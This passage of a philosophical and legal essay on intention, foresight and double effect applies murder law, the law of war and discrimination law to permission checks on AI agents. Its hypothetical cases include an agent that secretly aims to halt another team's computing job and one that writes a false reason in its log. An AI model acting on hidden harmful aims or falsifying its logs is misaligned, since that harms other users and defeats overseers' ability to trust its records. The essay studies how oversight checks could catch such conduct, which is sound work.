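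The three repairs were all meant to condemn the terror bomber, but they can give different results in Case B of the cloud bill. The agent could truthfully say that it needs the computing capacity, does not want the other team to lose $50,000, and would prefer that the job continue somewhere else. On Quinn's version this makes no difference, because the agent's plan works by interfering with the other team's job. On FitzPatrick's, the result depends on what the loss consists of. If the job keeps all its work in memory, stopping it arguably just is losing the work, whereas a penalty for a missed deadline would be a further consequence. Nelkin and Rickless's principle may not apply at all, since the cloud bill can fall without anyone being harmed and there is a 95% chance that nobody will be.

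The appeal to closeness may also be circular. Gilbert Harman suggested in 1976 that people's moral views influence what they call intentional, and experiments by Joshua Knobe later supported him. If people find a harm "too close" partly because they already think the action wrong, closeness can't explain why it is wrong.

### Whether a decision should look at motives

Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that double effect wrongly requires people to examine their own intentions to decide whether an act is permissible. In her 1991 article *Self-Defense*, a pilot has been ordered to bomb a town that has both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may do it. Thomson imagines telling him that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. She finds this answer absurd because the pilot needs to know about the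 factory, the hospital and the war, and would learn nothing relevant by examining his intentions.

Thomson gave a medical version of the objection in 1999. Suppose a patient in great pain needs an injection that will also kill him, and the only doctor available would give it in order to kill him, or can't work out what her own intention is. According to the doctrine of double effect, she must not give it. Thomson thought it couldn't be right to leave the patient suffering because of the doctor's state of mind.

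Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* explains why the doctrine nevertheless seems plausible. He distinguishes two uses of a moral principle. In its deliberative use, the principle determines what a person may do by identifying the considerations for and against an action. In its critical use, it is a standard for judging how the person decided, including whether they gave those considerations the right weight. A pilot who bombs a factory because he wants to kill the children next door has decided very badly. People can easily confuse that criticism with the claim that he wasn't permitted to bomb the factory.

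He offers another explanation of the bomber cases. The military value of destroying a factory can justify a raid that kills some civilians, while the value of terrifying the population can't. On this account, either pilot may attack if there is a factory to hit and the military gain is large enough, and neither may attack otherwise. Whether the raid is permissible depends on the circumstances, so it can be judged without knowing the pilot's intention. This fits Di Nucci's suspicion that readers of the bomber cases are reacting to a difference in available targets.

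Defenders of double effect can reasonably reply that it does give the pilot guidance. On their view, he is still forming his intention, so he doesn't have to look inward to discover it. He can ask, "May I bomb this town in order to kill the children?", which is an ordinary question about a plan. If the answer is no, he must not choose his height, timing and bomb load for that purpose, or go back to kill the children if he misses them.

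The answer works less well when the two aims would lead him to do exactly the same things. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick discusses Bentham's example of a man who prosecutes out of malice someone he believes guilty. Malice might tempt the prosecutor to take unfair advantage or add needless insults, and he can and should resist that. But Sidgwick doubted that anyone can choose which of two motives to act from when both prompt exactly the same action. If the prosecution is the man's clear duty and nobody else can do it so well, Sidgwick thought it absurd to tell him to drop it because he can't get rid of his malice. The same doubt applies to Pascal's heir, who would have to rejoice at his father's death for the money alone.

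Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions are irrelevant to permissibility, but he thinks the best-known arguments for this view are flawed. These include the arguments that double effect confuses two kinds of moral judgement, that people can't choose their intentions, and that it would be odd to consult them. In his view, the strongest evidence that intentions are irrelevant is that nobody has given a good argument that they are relevant. This position is more cautious than Thomson's, and it leaves open the possibility that someone will find such an argument.

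A permission check governs somebody else's action, whereas the pilot is deciding about their own. It isn't odd to consider another party's aims when deciding whether to let it act, and banks and employers do so routinely. Scanlon can accept this, since he grants that intentions help predict what a person will do next. Markoč makes the same point by saying that some things matter derivatively. A bad character, for instance, may matter because it signals a risk of future harm, even if it doesn't itself make the present action wrong.

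Suppose the agent in case B has a 5% chance of hitting the job with its first shutdown, which saves $4,000. If it misses, it tries up to four more groups of machines, each with a 5% chance of hitting the job and no saving. The chance that it hits the job at some point is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the expected loss is about $11,300. A check that included the agent's aim could take this into account at the start and deny permission. The agent in case A would stop after shutting down one group, so its expected loss would still be $2,500.

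But a check that reviews every action could allow the first shutdown and then block the second on its effects alone, because the second saves nothing and has an expected loss of $2,500. Predictions from aims therefore matter most when later actions won't be reviewed. The user might have approved all commands of the same form in advance, or the first action might give the agent a password that makes the later ones hard to see. In those cases the aim is useful evidence about effects, if it can be determined from something other than the log.

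A defender of double effect will say that aims matter for more than predicting behaviour. If the operator is going to retire the agent in case B after a single shutdown, there is no later behaviour to predict. The expected gain is still $1,500, so a check that uses aims only for prediction would allow the shutdown. Quinn would object that the agent is treating the other team's work as available for its own purposes, and that the team has grounds to complain about this even if the job survives.

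The company could give the shutdown to a different agent with no such aim. Thomson's argument from the harm of refusing is therefore weaker here, because her patient had no second doctor. But the other team would still face the same 5% risk from the same machines, so replacing the agent would make them no safer. It would stop the company from assisting a hostile plan, which some people will think worth doing for its own sake. For a check meant to prevent harm, though, aims seem useful almost entirely for prediction.

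Scanlon allows some exceptions in which a person's reasons affect what they may do. Someone who pretends to be a friend to gain some advantage wrongs the other person, who is relying on the friendship being sincere. Case C is a little like this, because the people who run the system rely on the agent's log to learn why it acted, and the agent writes something false in it. That is a reason to forbid agents to falsify their logs, but it doesn't help a check detect false entries.

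### Counting everything foreseen

Consequentialists deny that the distinction between intending and foreseeing has any moral weight of its own. If two actions have the same expected results, they argue, it can't be right to permit one and forbid the other. Sidgwick didn't go quite so far in *Methods of Ethics*, but he suggested removing much of the distinction by defining "intention", for exact moral or legal discussion, to include every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He reasoned that people choose the bad results they foresee along with the results they want, so they can't escape responsibility by pleading that they didn't want the bad ones, either for their own sake or as a means.

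Sidgwick used "motive" only for the results a person desires. A man who commits perjury to save his father has a good motive and a wrong intention. On this usage, both bombers intend the children's deaths, and only their motives differ.

Roughley gives an example that supports part of this. Gill drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks a terrible hangover. She accepts that risk, rather than merely predicting the hangover as a bystander might, because she chose the drunkenness and the probable headache together. Roughley still thinks that aiming at a result differs from accepting it, but he doubts that the difference matters in the way that double effect requires. He would decide how far a result is attributable to someone by how probable they thought it was, and evaluate their attitudes separately.

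Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, holds that English moral philosophy went wrong with Sidgwick's definition. She coined the word "consequentialism" for what followed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), she meant the view that a person's responsibility for something does not depend on whether they intend it, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning today. In a passage that Cavanaugh quotes, she complains that Sidgwick's move brought into moral theory considerations that people would once have regarded as temptations, such as those urged on a man by "wives and flattering friends". As part of this argument, she gives the example of a man who must choose between a disgraceful act and going to prison, which would leave a child without support.

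Anscombe also objects that if an action is only as bad as the results a person expected, someone can do a disgraceful thing, cause a disaster, and clear themselves by showing that they hadn't foreseen it. Her own principle is that people are responsible for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and aren't responsible for the bad consequences of good actions. This principle doesn't specify which actions are bad. Anscombe uses absolute prohibitions to identify some of them, and anyone who doesn't accept those prohibitions will need another way to do so.

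Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, draws on Anscombe's unpublished papers to show that she didn't let people off too lightly for their side effects. She distinguished between causing a death, being accountable for it, and being guilty of it. Being accountable means owing an explanation, and people owe one for everything they bring about voluntarily, including foreseen side effects. They are guilty if they have no explanation that clears them. A man who burns down a house for the insurance money, not caring whether anyone is inside, may be a murderer even though he didn't intend anyone's death.

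Suppose a driver is rushing a bomb out of town when a police officer jumps onto his car and blocks his view. The driver swerves to shake the officer off, and the officer falls into the traffic and dies. The driver is accountable for the death, but he is cleared of blame because he was saving the town. Someone who kills an innocent person as a means to an end has no such explanation.

On this reading, Sidgwick's reason for his definition is true, but it doesn't establish what consequentialists need. People can't disown a foreseen harm by saying they didn't want it, but they may be less answerable for it than for a harm they chose as a means, since a good enough excuse might exist for the first and not the second. Sidgwick may have meant only that people can't disown the harms they foresee. Cremaschi argues in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* that Anscombe misunderstood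 the history of utilitarianism. Sidgwick was recommending a use of words, and he also held that people have a duty to suppress their bad motives where they can.

Anscombe's position is weakest where intended and unintended deaths are hard to tell apart morally. She discussed two variations on the trapped caver case. In one, the people behind him escape by blowing him up with dynamite, and in the other, they escape by moving a rock that will roll down and crush his head. His death is a means in the first case and a side effect in the second, and she expected many philosophers to scorn this distinction. Part of her reply, as Stuchlik reports, was that people who would move the rock but not use the dynamite at least show that they refuse to use an innocent person's death as a means.

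She also suggested that moving the rock may be murder anyway if the situation makes the death certain or very likely. Stuchlik objects that this would also condemn raids on military targets with civilians close by, which double effect is supposed to allow. Her suggestion also concedes a good deal to her opponents, because the probability of the death, rather than its role in the plan, would then determine whether the act is murder.

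Her argument about prohibitions carries over to permission checks, but it doesn't favour judging agents by their aims. Suppose a company forbids its agents to delete another team's data under any circumstances, and then an outage occurs that can be ended quickly only by deleting some. If the company treats the losses from refusing exactly like the losses from deleting, it has to weigh them against each other, and the prohibition becomes just one more factor. A rule can stay absolute only if whoever enforces it may let some foreseeable losses happen. But the company can write such a rule about the deletion itself, and a check can apply it to every agent, whatever the agent's aim.

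Anscombe's complaint about unforeseen disasters also applies to a check that counts only the effects an agent foresaw. Such a check would reward the cloud-bill agent that never read the schedule showing a 30% risk. Anscombe treated some ignorance as voluntary, including ignorance of what a person could and should have found out, so she would hold a human in that position accountable for the lost job. A check based on foreseeable effects gives a similar result before the shutdown, and no one has to decide whether an AI agent can be negligent.

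## Intention and foresight in criminal law and the law of war

Sidgwick wanted lawyers as well as moral philosophers to count every foreseen result as intended. Criminal courts have had to decide how far to treat foreseen results this way, because a person who causes a death may be convicted of murder, a lesser offence or nothing, depending on what they had in mind.

### Bentham's oblique intention

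Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, distinguished direct from oblique intention in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He calls a result directly intentional when the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. He calls it obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it played no part in their decision to act.

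His example is Sir Walter Tyrrel, whose arrow killed King William II of England during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of hitting the king, or saw no danger of it, he killed him unintentionally. If he aimed at a stag and had no wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit one as the other, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional as an end, and if he did it to rob the body, the death was directly intentional as a means.

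Bentham's definition leaves the threshold for oblique intention vague. In case A of the cloud bill, the agent has considered a 5% chance of stopping the other team's job. It hardly regards that result as likely, but it does see some danger, so the case fits neither oblique intention nor Bentham's description of an accident. Much of the later case law concerns how likely a result must seem before a court will treat it as intended.

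Gould writes in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* that English-speaking legal systems generally follow the utilitarians and count as intended any result that a person foresees as liable to happen. This fairly describes English murder law around 1961, but the courts and Parliament have since greatly narrowed what counts as intended.

### The English murder cases

In England and Wales, murder means unlawfully killing someone while intending to kill or cause really serious injury. A judge must impose a life sentence for murder but can choose the sentence for manslaughter, which covers most killings that are less culpable than murder.

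In *DPP v Smith*, reported in 1961, a police constable told Smith to stop his car, which had stolen goods in it. Smith accelerated with the constable clinging to the side and swerved to shake him off. The constable fell in front of another car and died. (Anscombe's driver with the bomb is in much the same position but has a far better reason for not stopping.) The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that this was murder, and that Smith must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his place would have foreseen.

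So for a few years a person could be guilty of murder because an effect of their act was foreseeable. Lawyers criticised the decision heavily, and many trial judges reportedly ignored it. Parliament reversed it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. Under that section, a jury need not conclude that someone intended or foresaw a result just because it was a natural and probable consequence of their actions. The jury must decide from all the evidence what the person actually intended or foresaw.

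That still left the question of how much actual foresight was enough. Mrs Hyam was jealous of Mrs Booth, whom she expected to marry her former lover. She set fire to Mrs Booth's house with petrol at night and killed two of the children asleep inside. She said she had only wanted to frighten Mrs Booth. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if she knew that death or serious injury was highly probable. The House of Lords upheld her conviction in 1974 by three votes to two, but the judges in the majority disagreed about whether the result had to be highly probable, probable or merely a serious risk.

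Mrs Hyam had made sure beforehand that Mr Jones wasn't in the house, and had taken care not to wake anybody. Lord Hailsham, one of the judges, thought this made it plain that she intended to expose the people inside to danger. Investigators could look for similar evidence in an agent's records. If an agent copies its own files to safety before running a command it describes as harmless, it presumably expected the command to destroy something.

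The House of Lords narrowed the legal meaning of intention in *R v Moloney* (1985). Moloney, a soldier, was drinking with his stepfather when they competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. By Moloney's account, his stepfather then dared him to pull the trigger, and he did so without aiming. The shot killed his stepfather from about six feet away. The trial judge had told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees will probably happen, whether he desires it or not. The House of Lords rejected this definition and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Bridge, who gave the main judgment, said that foresight is only evidence of intention, and that the probability a person foresees must be "little short of overwhelming" to establish intention.

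Lord Bridge illustrated intention with a man at London Airport who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. The man only wants to escape pursuit, and Manchester is the last place he wants to be, but Lord Bridge held that he clearly intends to go there. Arriving in Manchester is a side effect by the rough test for a means given earlier, because the man's plan would work just as well if the plane landed somewhere else. Lord Bridge therefore treats an inevitable side effect as intended, which fits awkwardly with his view that foresight and intention are different things.

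Lord Bridge suggested that juries ask whether the death was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. This guidance left out probability and caused trouble within a year. Two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge in front of a taxi taking another miner to work, killing the driver. They said they had meant to block the road and frighten the passenger. A jury that had heard Lord Bridge's questions convicted them of murder, and the appeal courts held the questions were misleading.

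The Court of Appeal tried to settle the matter in *R v Nedrick* (1986). Nedrick had a grudge against a woman, poured paraffin through her letterbox at night and set it alight. Her twelve-year-old son died. Nedrick told the police that he did it "Just to wake her up and frighten her." The facts were very close to those of Mrs Hyam's case, but the court replaced his murder conviction with manslaughter because the trial judge had again told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he knew that serious injury was highly probable.

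Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, proposed a new jury direction for the rare cases that need one. Under it, jurors may not infer the necessary intention unless they feel sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords approved Lord Lane's virtual certainty direction, changing "infer" to "find". Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge gave the virtual certainty direction one day, but the next day he told the jury they could convict if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk". Lord Steyn held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), and the House of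 Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter.

Lord Steyn accepted that the virtual certainty test might let some terrorists escape a murder conviction. In Lord Bridge's example, a terrorist plants a bomb and gives enough warning for the public to leave, knowing that a bomb disposal team will almost certainly try to defuse it. If the bomb kills one of the team, the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought a manslaughter verdict was adequate because it can also carry a life sentence.

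### Whether certain foresight is intention

Lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing a death as virtually certain amounts to intending it or is only evidence from which a jury may find intention. Lord Steyn said in *Woollin* that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the direction he approved does not require jurors to find intention when a defendant had such foresight. It only bars them from finding it in other cases.

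*Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reports that the Court of Appeal took the second view in *R v Matthews* (2003), where the defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river. The court held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that they had to find intention if the defendants had foreseen his death as virtually certain. The legal scholars Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth complain that nobody has explained when a jury should find such foresight but not intention. In 2006, the Law Commission had defended leaving juries this freedom as "the price of avoiding complexity".

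The view that foresight is only evidence of intention is hard to make sense of if intention means having an aim. Strategic Bomber may be certain that the children will die, but his certainty is almost no evidence that he is trying to kill them. The other view is clearer, but it stretches the meaning of "intention" and could make a doctor guilty of murder for giving a dying patient painkillers that are sure to shorten his life. Tadros suggests defining intention narrowly and then listing other states of mind that are also enough for murder. This seems the better approach, and it would also suit a permission check, which could block a harm that an agent foresees without treating that harm as the agent's aim.

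Courts usually have to infer both foresight and intention. In *[2008] EWCA Crim 1222*, an appeal summarised by the LCCSA, a teenager had started a fire in his house while his family slept and walked away once it had taken hold. The court thought it an overwhelming inference that he had realised death or serious injury was virtually certain.

For most permissions, a threshold of virtual certainty would be far too high. In case A, the loss of the other team's job would not count at either 5% or 30%. But an approval that covers many actions might meet the threshold. If a user approves 100 shutdowns in advance and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping someone's job, the chance of stopping at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The user can then be practically certain that somebody will lose work, even though no single shutdown comes close to the threshold.

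People who give permission are in some ways more like accomplices than killers, because someone else performs the act. English courts used to convict an accomplice of murder if they took part in one crime and foresaw that their partner might intentionally kill or seriously injure someone. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a "wrong turn". It held that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foresight is only evidence of that intent. This rule makes sense as a limit on murder convictions, but it would be a poor reason for a company to approve an agent's action while foreseeing that it might destroy another team's work.

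The law may soon change again. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) provisionally proposes keeping the mandatory life sentence for people who intended to kill and creating a second degree of murder for those who intended only serious injury. According to its *Law of homicide* (2026) page, the consultation ran until 30 September 2026 and the final report is due in 2028.

### The four levels in the Model Penal Code

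American lawyers avoid part of the English dispute by giving foresight its own name. In 1962, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, published the Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislatures, and many states have adopted parts of it. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault. Applied to a harmful result, they work as follows:

| Level | State of mind | Version of the cloud bill |
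|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious object is to cause the result | The agent hopes to stop the job, as in case B |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that they will cause it | The agent can see the job running and shuts the machine down to save money |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent knows that the risk is 30% and goes ahead |
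| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | The agent never reads the schedule that shows the 30% risk |

For the lower two levels, recklessness and negligence, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Judging this involves considering the purpose of the conduct, so even recklessness depends on more than probabilities. A surgeon and a drunk driver might impose the same risk of death, but the surgeon has a good reason to.

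Under the Model Penal Code, knowledge is enough for most serious crimes. Its definition of murder covers killing purposely or knowingly, as well as some extremely reckless killings. So someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo commits murder if he is practically certain that the passengers will die, even though he gains nothing from their deaths. Where a statute defines a crime without mentioning a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness.

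Some crimes do require purpose. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the US Supreme Court gave treason, attempt and conspiracy as examples. A person commits treason by giving help to an enemy only if they mean to help the enemy. For attempt and conspiracy, the Court explained that a heightened mental state separates a crime from behaviour that would otherwise be innocuous. Buying a can of petrol is innocent, but someone who buys it as part of an agreement to burn down a house may be guilty of conspiracy. (The Code makes an exception for some attempts, where it is enough to believe that the act will cause the prohibited result.)

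This is a fairly good legal argument for considering an agent's aims. A permission check is also made before any harm has occurred, often on actions that look harmless, and criminal law relies most on purpose in such cases. But the state requires proof of a criminal purpose because it needs a strong reason to punish someone who has hurt nobody, and a company needs much less reason to refuse an agent's request. If the expected damage is too great, the company can refuse without showing that the agent intends any harm.

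The Code's ranking is also a poor guide to danger. The agent in the top row of the table has a 5% chance of stopping the job, for an expected loss of $2,500, while the agent in the row below is practically certain to stop it, for an expected loss of nearly $50,000. Purpose ranks above knowledge because it usually deserves more blame, but a company protecting the other team's work would worry more about the second agent.

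The Code also has a provision for people who avoid finding things out. If a crime requires knowledge that some fact exists, being aware of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believed it didn't. An agent that suspects a machine is in use and avoids checking could be in a similar position. The provision doesn't cover an agent that never thinks of the schedule, which would at most be negligent.

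### Pain relief and *Vacco v. Quill*

The US Supreme Court came close to adopting double effect in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). New York made it a crime to help someone commit suicide but allowed patients to refuse life-saving treatment. Timothy Quill, two other doctors and three gravely ill patients argued that the state was treating similar people differently, since patients who refused treatment and patients who sought help with suicide both wanted to hasten their deaths. The Court unanimously upheld the ban.

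Chief Justice Rehnquist relied on both causation and intent. He reasoned that a patient who refuses a ventilator dies of the underlying disease, and that a doctor who removes it may intend only to respect the patient's wishes. Similarly, a doctor who gives strong painkillers may sometimes hasten death but may intend only to relieve pain, whereas a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient to die. He compared the doctor who gives painkillers to General Eisenhower, who knew that many of the soldiers he sent to the Normandy beaches would be killed but whose purpose was to liberate Europe.

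The decision gives the doctrine only modest support. The Court had to decide whether New York had a rational basis for its distinction, and a legislature can have one without being right about the ethics. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result, doubted that the doctors' intentions always differ, because a doctor who prescribes lethal drugs may also be trying to relieve suffering. Quill had argued in 1993 that doctors' intentions at the end of life are often ambiguous, even to the doctors themselves.

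The Court's example also depends on a medical assumption that is probably wrong in most cases. Portenoy and colleagues (2006) studied 725 American hospice patients taking opioids and found only a weak association between higher final doses and earlier death, some of which could be because patients closer to death need more pain relief. Evidence on sedation, which doctors use when other treatments fail, is similar. Maltoni and colleagues (2009) followed 518 Italian hospice patients and found a median survival of 12 days with sedation and 9 days without it. A 2015 Cochrane review of 14 studies also found no evidence that sedation shortened life. None of these studies were randomised, so they can't rule out a small effect or an effect in particular patients. A large enough overdose can still kill.

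If properly adjusted pain relief rarely hastens death, doctors seldom need double effect to justify it. Outsiders can also use the dose to judge a doctor's aim, because a doctor treating pain will normally raise it in steps and stop when the patient is comfortable. In 1992, an English jury convicted Dr Nigel Cox of attempted murder after he injected a dying patient with potassium chloride, which stops the heart and doesn't relieve pain. His choice of drug was strong evidence of his aim, whatever he felt about her suffering. A hospital rule about the drug and the dose could also have prevented the injection without anyone asking about his intentions.

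### Two tests in the law of war

The law of war restricts both what an attacker aims at and how much incidental harm the attacker may expect to cause. The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of an attack, as well as violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. No military advantage can justify breaking these rules. It also prohibits attacking a lawful target if the attacker may expect to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Terror Bomber's raid is therefore unlawful however useful it would be. Whether Strategic Bomber's raid is lawful depends on how many children he should expect to kill and how much military advantage destroying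 the munitions plant would bring.

The law of war resembles double effect, which has separate conditions on intention and proportion, but lawyers reviewing a raid can do much of their work without investigating anyone's motives. They can see from the plan whether the target is a school or a factory. The bomber cases are harder when both pilots attack the same plant, because a legal adviser who sees only the target, the weapons and the casualty estimate cannot tell the two plans apart.

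The Protocol doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are excessive for a given advantage, much as double effect doesn't supply a multiplier for intended harm. It is more specific about whose expectations count. In the *Galić* case (2003), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. A commander is therefore judged by what he would have learned from the reports on his desk, even if he didn't read them. This test is very close to the definition of a foreseeable effect used for permissions here.

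Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible before an attack to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. These duties apply even when the expected harm would not be excessive, so they partly meet Walzer's demand that attackers accept a burden to make civilians safer. Gould thinks double effect on its own is too permissive about foreseen deaths, and such precautions are one way to make it stricter.

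Criminal liability requires more than a breach of these planning rules. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge for most crimes. Under article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have interpreted that phrase as requiring virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk isn't enough. The treaty therefore counts foresight of a virtually certain consequence as intent, whereas English law leaves the status of such foresight unclear.

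Under Article 8 of the statute, the International Criminal Court can convict a commander of launching a disproportionate attack only if they knew it would cause "clearly excessive" incidental harm. The Protocol requires a commander to call off an attack if they should expect excessive harm. Punishment therefore depends much more on the commander's state of mind than the Protocol's rule does, which depends mainly on foreseeable effects.

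### What carries over to permissions

A permission check has more in common with article 57 than with a murder trial. Trials take place after the harm, when there is time to argue about a defendant's state of mind, and they can still get it wrong. In Moloney's case, a constable recalled him saying that it was "kill or be killed", but Moloney later signed a statement describing a drunken contest. A jury heard him give evidence and convicted him of murder. More than three years after the shooting, the House of Lords decided that the conviction couldn't stand. A check on an agent's command may have to be made within a few seconds, using only a log.

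Doubt about intention also has different consequences in a criminal trial and a permission check. Lord Bridge quoted a 1947 ruling that a jury left in doubt about a defendant's intention must acquit, a rule that protects people from wrongful punishment. A permission check that followed the same rule would have to allow every action unless somebody could prove that the agent meant harm, so it would nearly always allow the agent in case C to proceed. Refusing a shutdown costs the user's team up to $4,000 in savings and punishes nobody, so the check can reasonably resolve doubt in favor of the people who might lose their work.

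Courts treat what defendants say about their aims as one piece of evidence among others. In *Nedrick*, the Court of Appeal told juries to consider what the defendant said along with what he did. But a defendant's claim that he only meant to frighten the victim doesn't excuse a killing he knew was virtually certain. A check could treat an agent's stated aim in the same way. An admission of a harmful aim, as in case B, is worth acting on because an agent has little reason to invent one. An innocent explanation deserves much less weight, since a harmful agent would offer one too.

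The legal categories may not fit AI agents at all, and some lawyers have proposed standards that don't require an AI system to have intentions. The precautions in article 57 avoid most of this difficulty, because planners can verify a target or choose a safer method without deciding whether the weapon has intentions. The Protocol also requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Permission to shut down a machine could likewise lapse if another team starts a job on it after the command passes the check. A company can also ask the people at risk whether they agree, which a commander usually can't do.

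## Stated purposes and foreseeable effects in civil and regulatory law

Employers and government agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions, and people harmed by a decision may suspect that the stated reason is false. A court can test whether the reason is true, or it can examine whom the decision affects, regardless of the reason. American discrimination law uses both methods, for different kinds of claims.

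### "Because of" and "in spite of"

In 1971 Helen Feeney, a Massachusetts state employee, had the second-highest score for a job with the state's Board of Dental Examiners, but she was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. State law put every qualified veteran ahead of every non-veteran, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), she argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She said the legislators must have meant to exclude women, because people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions.

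The Supreme Court agreed that the legislators could foresee the effect on women, but it upheld the law by seven votes to two. It held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a course at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. This is close to the rough test for telling a means from a side effect, since Massachusetts would presumably have wanted to reward its veterans even if half of them had been women. The Court added that when harm to a group is inevitable, judges may infer that the legislators wanted it, but not if a legitimate policy explains the harm and the other evidence supports that explanation.

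*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) had taken the opposite approach to a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. Duke Power's plant in North Carolina had openly confined black workers to its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, for jobs in the better departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men.

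The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the requirements were still unlawful, because Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Duke Power hadn't shown that the diploma or the tests measured anyone's ability to do the jobs, and white employees hired before the diploma rule were doing those jobs well without a diploma.

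Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment claims, which are based on motive, from disparate impact claims, which are based on consequences. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In a disparate impact case, the worker first identifies a practice that falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Purpose still matters a little, because judging whether a practice is necessary requires knowing what it is for.

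In the cloud bill example, *Feeney*'s test would distinguish case A, where the agent accepts a risk to the other team's job, from case B, where it hopes to stop the job. Under the *Griggs* test, both cases would depend on the same two questions: whether the company needed to shut down these particular machines, and whether asking the other team first would have worked as well.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the order, such liability pushes employers to consider race in order to balance their workforces. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close by the end of September 2025 any complaints based only on impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own impact rules for organisations that receive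 federal money. A president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring impact claims under Title VII. But they have lost the commission's help investigating those claims, which usually require statistics that a single applicant doesn't have.

### Testing a reason for pretext

A worker who alleges disparate treatment has to deal with the employer's explanation. Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs in 1964. He accused the company of racism and joined a "stall-in", in which protesters stopped their cars on the roads to the plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, he applied, and it turned him down because of the protest. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) the Supreme Court set out a way of testing such a reason:

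1. The worker shows facts that would look suspicious if nobody explained them. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason. As the Court explained in a later case, the employer has to produce some evidence for the reason but doesn't have to persuade the judge that it was the real one.
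3. The worker tries to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning a false reason that covers the true one.

For the third step, the Court suggested comparing Green with white employees who had done something equally serious. If the company had kept or rehired them, the stall-in wouldn't explain why it rejected Green. The company's earlier treatment of Green and its general record with minority workers were also relevant. When the case went back to the trial court, Green failed to prove pretext and lost.

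Showing that a stated reason is false does not always show what the true one was. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved both reasons an employer gave for dismissing a black supervisor, but still ruled for the employer because his manager might have disliked him personally. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that a court that disbelieves the employer's reasons may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

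The comparison in the third step would work on an agent if the agent has made enough choices to compare. Suppose that in case C, where the agent's log falsely gives only the bill as its reason, there are twenty equally idle groups of machines, and the other team's job could be on any of three of them. If the agent shuts down one group and it is one of those three, that is hardly evidence of anything, because a random choice would have had the same result 15% of the time. If the agent shuts down exactly those three groups, a random choice of three would have had only a 1 in 1,140 chance of matching. Idleness no longer explains the pattern, though *Hicks* is a reminder that something harmless might, such as a list that happens to put those groups first.

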